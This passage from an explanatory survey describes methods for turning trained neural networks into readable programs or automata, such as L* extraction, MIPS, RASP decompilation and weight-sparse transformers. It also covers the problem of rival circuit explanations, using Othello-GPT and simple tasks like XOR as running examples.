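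This test is unusual because experts had to use the concept to find good moves. Researchers often judge whether a feature is readable by whether they can describe it, which leaves room for wishful thinking. The test had only four players, though, and strong players can also improve by practising on similar positions. Comparing them with players who studied equally difficult positions chosen by another method would show how much the extracted concepts added.

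The method is also better suited to studying strategy than rules. The grandmasters already knew which moves were legal, and they could have learned a useful concept even if AlphaZero's representation of legality were impossible to read.

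## Can learned rules be turned into a program that a person can read?

If researchers could convert Othello-GPT's weights into something like the forty-line Othello program, they could check the rules it learned by reading them. So far they have done this only for networks that do much simpler tasks. Other researchers make the rules readable from the start, for example by training networks with very few connections or by writing the rules as code.

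### Questioning a network until a state machine fits

A finite-state machine, or automaton, is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Some states accept the input so far and the others reject it. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts such a machine from a recurrent network that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it.

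The method relies on L*, an algorithm from 1987 that needs answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is whether the network accepts a given string. The answer to an equivalence query is whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, a string on which they differ.

Suppose a network reads a record of an Othello game, where M is a move and P is a missed turn, and accepts it if the game is still going. Two missed turns in a row end the game. The network accepts the empty record, M, and P, so the algorithm proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns PP, which the network rejects. The empty record and P must therefore lead to different states, because adding a P to each ends the game only in the second case. PM leads back to the starting state, because adding a P to it doesn't end the game. PP leads to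 a third state, and the automaton stays there whatever symbol comes next.

| State | Next state after M | Next state after P | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing | Playing | One pass | Yes |
| One pass | Playing | Over | Yes |
| Over | Over | Over | No |

The algorithm finds the three states, but a person has to name them.

Equivalence queries are hard to answer because nobody can try every string. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's state vectors into regions. A program steps through both automata in parallel until they disagree, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the rougher one was wrong, the program divides a region further and starts again. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either one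 matches the network.

The method found the correct automaton in under 2 seconds for each of seven standard test languages, which need at most five states. In 54 further runs on random languages, with a 30-second limit, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. Some of these networks had 500 numbers per layer, so a large network isn't necessarily a problem if its behaviour is simple.

A network trained to recognise simple email addresses was much harder to convert into an automaton. It had made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the method soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds the proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples, and the next refinement ran out of time. The method exposed errors that the test had missed, but it didn't produce a readable description of the network.

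Board games need far more states than this. An automaton needs separate states for any two positions that allow different legal continuations. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, and discs can be arranged on an Othello board with the four central squares occupied in about 7 × 10²⁹ ways, though many of these can't occur in a game. Even a perfect automaton for tic-tac-toe would be a long list of states, and a reader would have to work out the idea of three in a row from it.

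### Finding variables inside the states

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces such lists with formulas. Its system, MIPS, searches for a small recurrent network that does a task perfectly, then uses symmetries like the earlier ones to simplify its weights. It groups the network's state vectors into clusters and tries to interpret each cluster as a set of whole numbers or bits. For example, if the state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a program can store k instead. MIPS then searches for short formulas that describe how these variables change.

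A network that adds two binary numbers had four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, an output digit a and a carry b. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. When both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the program outputs 0 and carries 1, as in addition on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Testing the network on examples could never establish that. But the proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only if the two really match.

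MIPS, a method for converting trained neural networks into readable programs, solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to convert it. The largest network needed a state of 81 numbers, but some quite small changes to a task were enough to make the method fail.

| Task | Solved | Not solved |
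|---|---|---|
| Whether the last few bits contain an odd number of 1s | Last 2 or 3 bits | Last 4 bits |
| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |

Part of the difficulty may be the number of ways to label the clusters. To read b bits from 2ᵇ clusters, MIPS tries all (2ᵇ)! assignments, which is 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues themselves mention noisy clusters and networks that calculate with continuous quantities, such as those that find the most common number in a list.

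### Translating a transformer line by line

MIPS relies on a state that the network carries from step to step, which a transformer like Othello-GPT doesn't have. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" and "aggregate" represent attention by weighting earlier positions and averaging their contents, and an "element-wise" operation represents an MLP.

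A GPT-2-style transformer provably has an exact translation into this language, provided that a linear step can stand in for its normalisation. The translation follows every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A second stage removes the lines that barely affect the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with standard ones such as "choose the previous position".

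In one task, networks had to find the most frequent character in a string. The program translated from a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the one from a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Both shrank to three lines that compute how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested whether the networks could handle inputs of up to 150. They counted a conversion as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network, at every position that counted in training, for at least 90% of inputs. Conversion succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages for which a network could handle longer inputs. It failed on all six problems for which the networks could not handle them.

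The researchers take this as evidence that networks which generalise to longer inputs often contain simple programs, while the others rely on something messier. A method that could tell the two kinds of network apart would be useful for Othello-GPT. But the conversion failed for five of the languages even though the networks did generalise, so a failure is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program, for instance when the normalisation has no good linear replacement. A program with a 90% match could also leave out a rule that rarely matters, such as how to flip a line of six discs.

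The networks were also smaller than Othello-GPT, with one to four layers and widths of 16 to 256.

### Networks built to be read

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) change the architecture to make it easier to convert into a program. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each part of the network appends its result to the list instead of adding it to the existing values. By the end of training, each attention head copies one earlier number, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. An algorithm then identifies what each head copies and searches for a formula that fits each MLP. For the XOR of two bits, it found x + y − 2xy.

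The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks and nearly perfect on two more. On the other two, division by 3 and motion in a magnetic field, they were right only 67% and 2% of the time. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. But the researchers left out tasks whose rules they couldn't express with the available mathematical operators, and they acknowledged giving up expressive power for readability. Since each head copies only one number, combining information from many positions can require more layers as the input gets longer.

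In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained fairly standard transformers to predict Python code, but set all except the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same average prediction error.

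One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The models could still do each task when the researchers disabled everything outside its circuit, but did much worse when they disabled only the circuit.

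Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They studied three circuits chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Some neurons in these circuits also had other meanings in ordinary code. Othello-GPT is small enough that size alone wouldn't prevent someone from training a sparse version.

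Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that researchers can try to explain weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, a much larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Writing the rules or the state explicitly

An agent can also write the rules of a game as ordinary code, called a code world model. The agent records what happens after each move, runs its program on the same positions, and corrects the program wherever the prediction was wrong. A person can read the resulting program, and it can simulate any number of moves without the blurring that affects MuZero's decoded boards.

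But a program can match every recorded game and still be wrong if those games never test one of its rules. For example, an agent that had never seen a player trap three discs in a line could write a program that flips at most two, which would describe the variant NoMidFlip instead of ordinary Othello. The agent could check this by deliberately trapping three discs, but it would have to come up with that test. It also needs to identify the objects in the game before it can write rules about them, which is much easier with a board than with a screen of pixels.

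Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to States*, discuss this problem in video game simulators. Most of these simulators keep the game's state in recent images or in a latent vector. The same blow may kill a character or only wound it, depending on the character's remaining health, which the images may not show. A simulator with an explicit state would store health as a number that anyone can read and check.

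The main drawback of explicit states is that a simulator can learn from them only if it has recordings in which every frame comes with the true values, and these are scarce. Li, Meng and colleagues collected just over 90 hours of them from the game Black Myth: Wukong. They also point out that a list of values only partly captures continuous movement, and that existing systems make little use of such values to generate images. AnimeGamer, for example, predicts a character's stamina at every step, but the prediction doesn't directly affect the images. If a neural network computes the next values, the update rule remains unreadable even when the state is fully explicit.

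Strategies can also be written as programs. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns chess tactics as logical rules. In its notation, a fork is a move after which the moved piece attacks two different squares. The system learned from 1,297 positions and moves from beginners' games, and its rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a weak test. The researchers built in the requirement that moves be legal, so the system learned only strategy.

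Krishnan and colleagues also trained a transformer to write short programs that control an agent on a grid. Its programs matched or beat those of an earlier system, LEAPS, on five of six tasks. The transformer tried 28 to 63 programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS, though it had first learned from 50,000 example programs. On the house-cleaning task, its best program scored only 0.23 out of a possible 1.1. The study does not establish whether people understand the learned strategies or play better after reading them.

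### Several programs for one network

A program extracted from a network can give all the right answers and still work differently from the network. For example, one program for XOR could check "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 if only the first is true. Another could check "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true. If A and B are both 1, both programs output 0, but both checks are true in the first program and false in the second.

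Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how often the usual tests fail to distinguish between such explanations. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small, with two hidden layers of three neurons, so that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also tested two different algorithms by swapping activations between inputs, the same kind of test that Sutter and colleagues examined, and both passed perfectly.

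No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These totals exaggerate the number of different algorithms because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Some interpretations also come from forcing each neuron's value to be 0 or 1, even if the neuron simply adds its two inputs.

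| Inputs | Neuron | Counted as 1 above 0.5 | Counted as 1 above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron looks like "or" with the lower threshold and like "and" with the higher one. "Counts the ones" describes it better than either, but the search allowed only logic gates. That restriction doesn't change the fact that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test.

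Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, and an explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Someone who only wants the rules of a game can use any program that gives the right legal moves in every position. The smallest automaton for a given behaviour is even unique, apart from the names of its states, no matter how a network stores that behaviour. But someone who wants to know which weights to change, or how the network will fail, needs the mechanism the network actually uses.

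Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which require an explanation to cover the whole network, with a reason for leaving any part out. Gao and colleagues partly do this by disabling first everything outside a circuit and then the circuit itself. Huang and colleagues start from an exact translation of the weights, so each line left after pruning corresponds to part of the network. Different pruning settings can still produce different programs, though the programs are often similar.

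The networks in the XOR study are far simpler than Othello-GPT, and larger networks that do many things may have fewer rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

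Rival explanations sometimes make different predictions about unusual inputs. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list of brackets is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 symbols they give 0.05. A program that counted brackets exactly would handle long lists, but this circuit should fail on them. The full network did fail on them, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

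That kind of test can't distinguish a general Othello routine from a complete list of the 960 patterns, but researchers could damage part of the network and see whether it loses one pattern or many.
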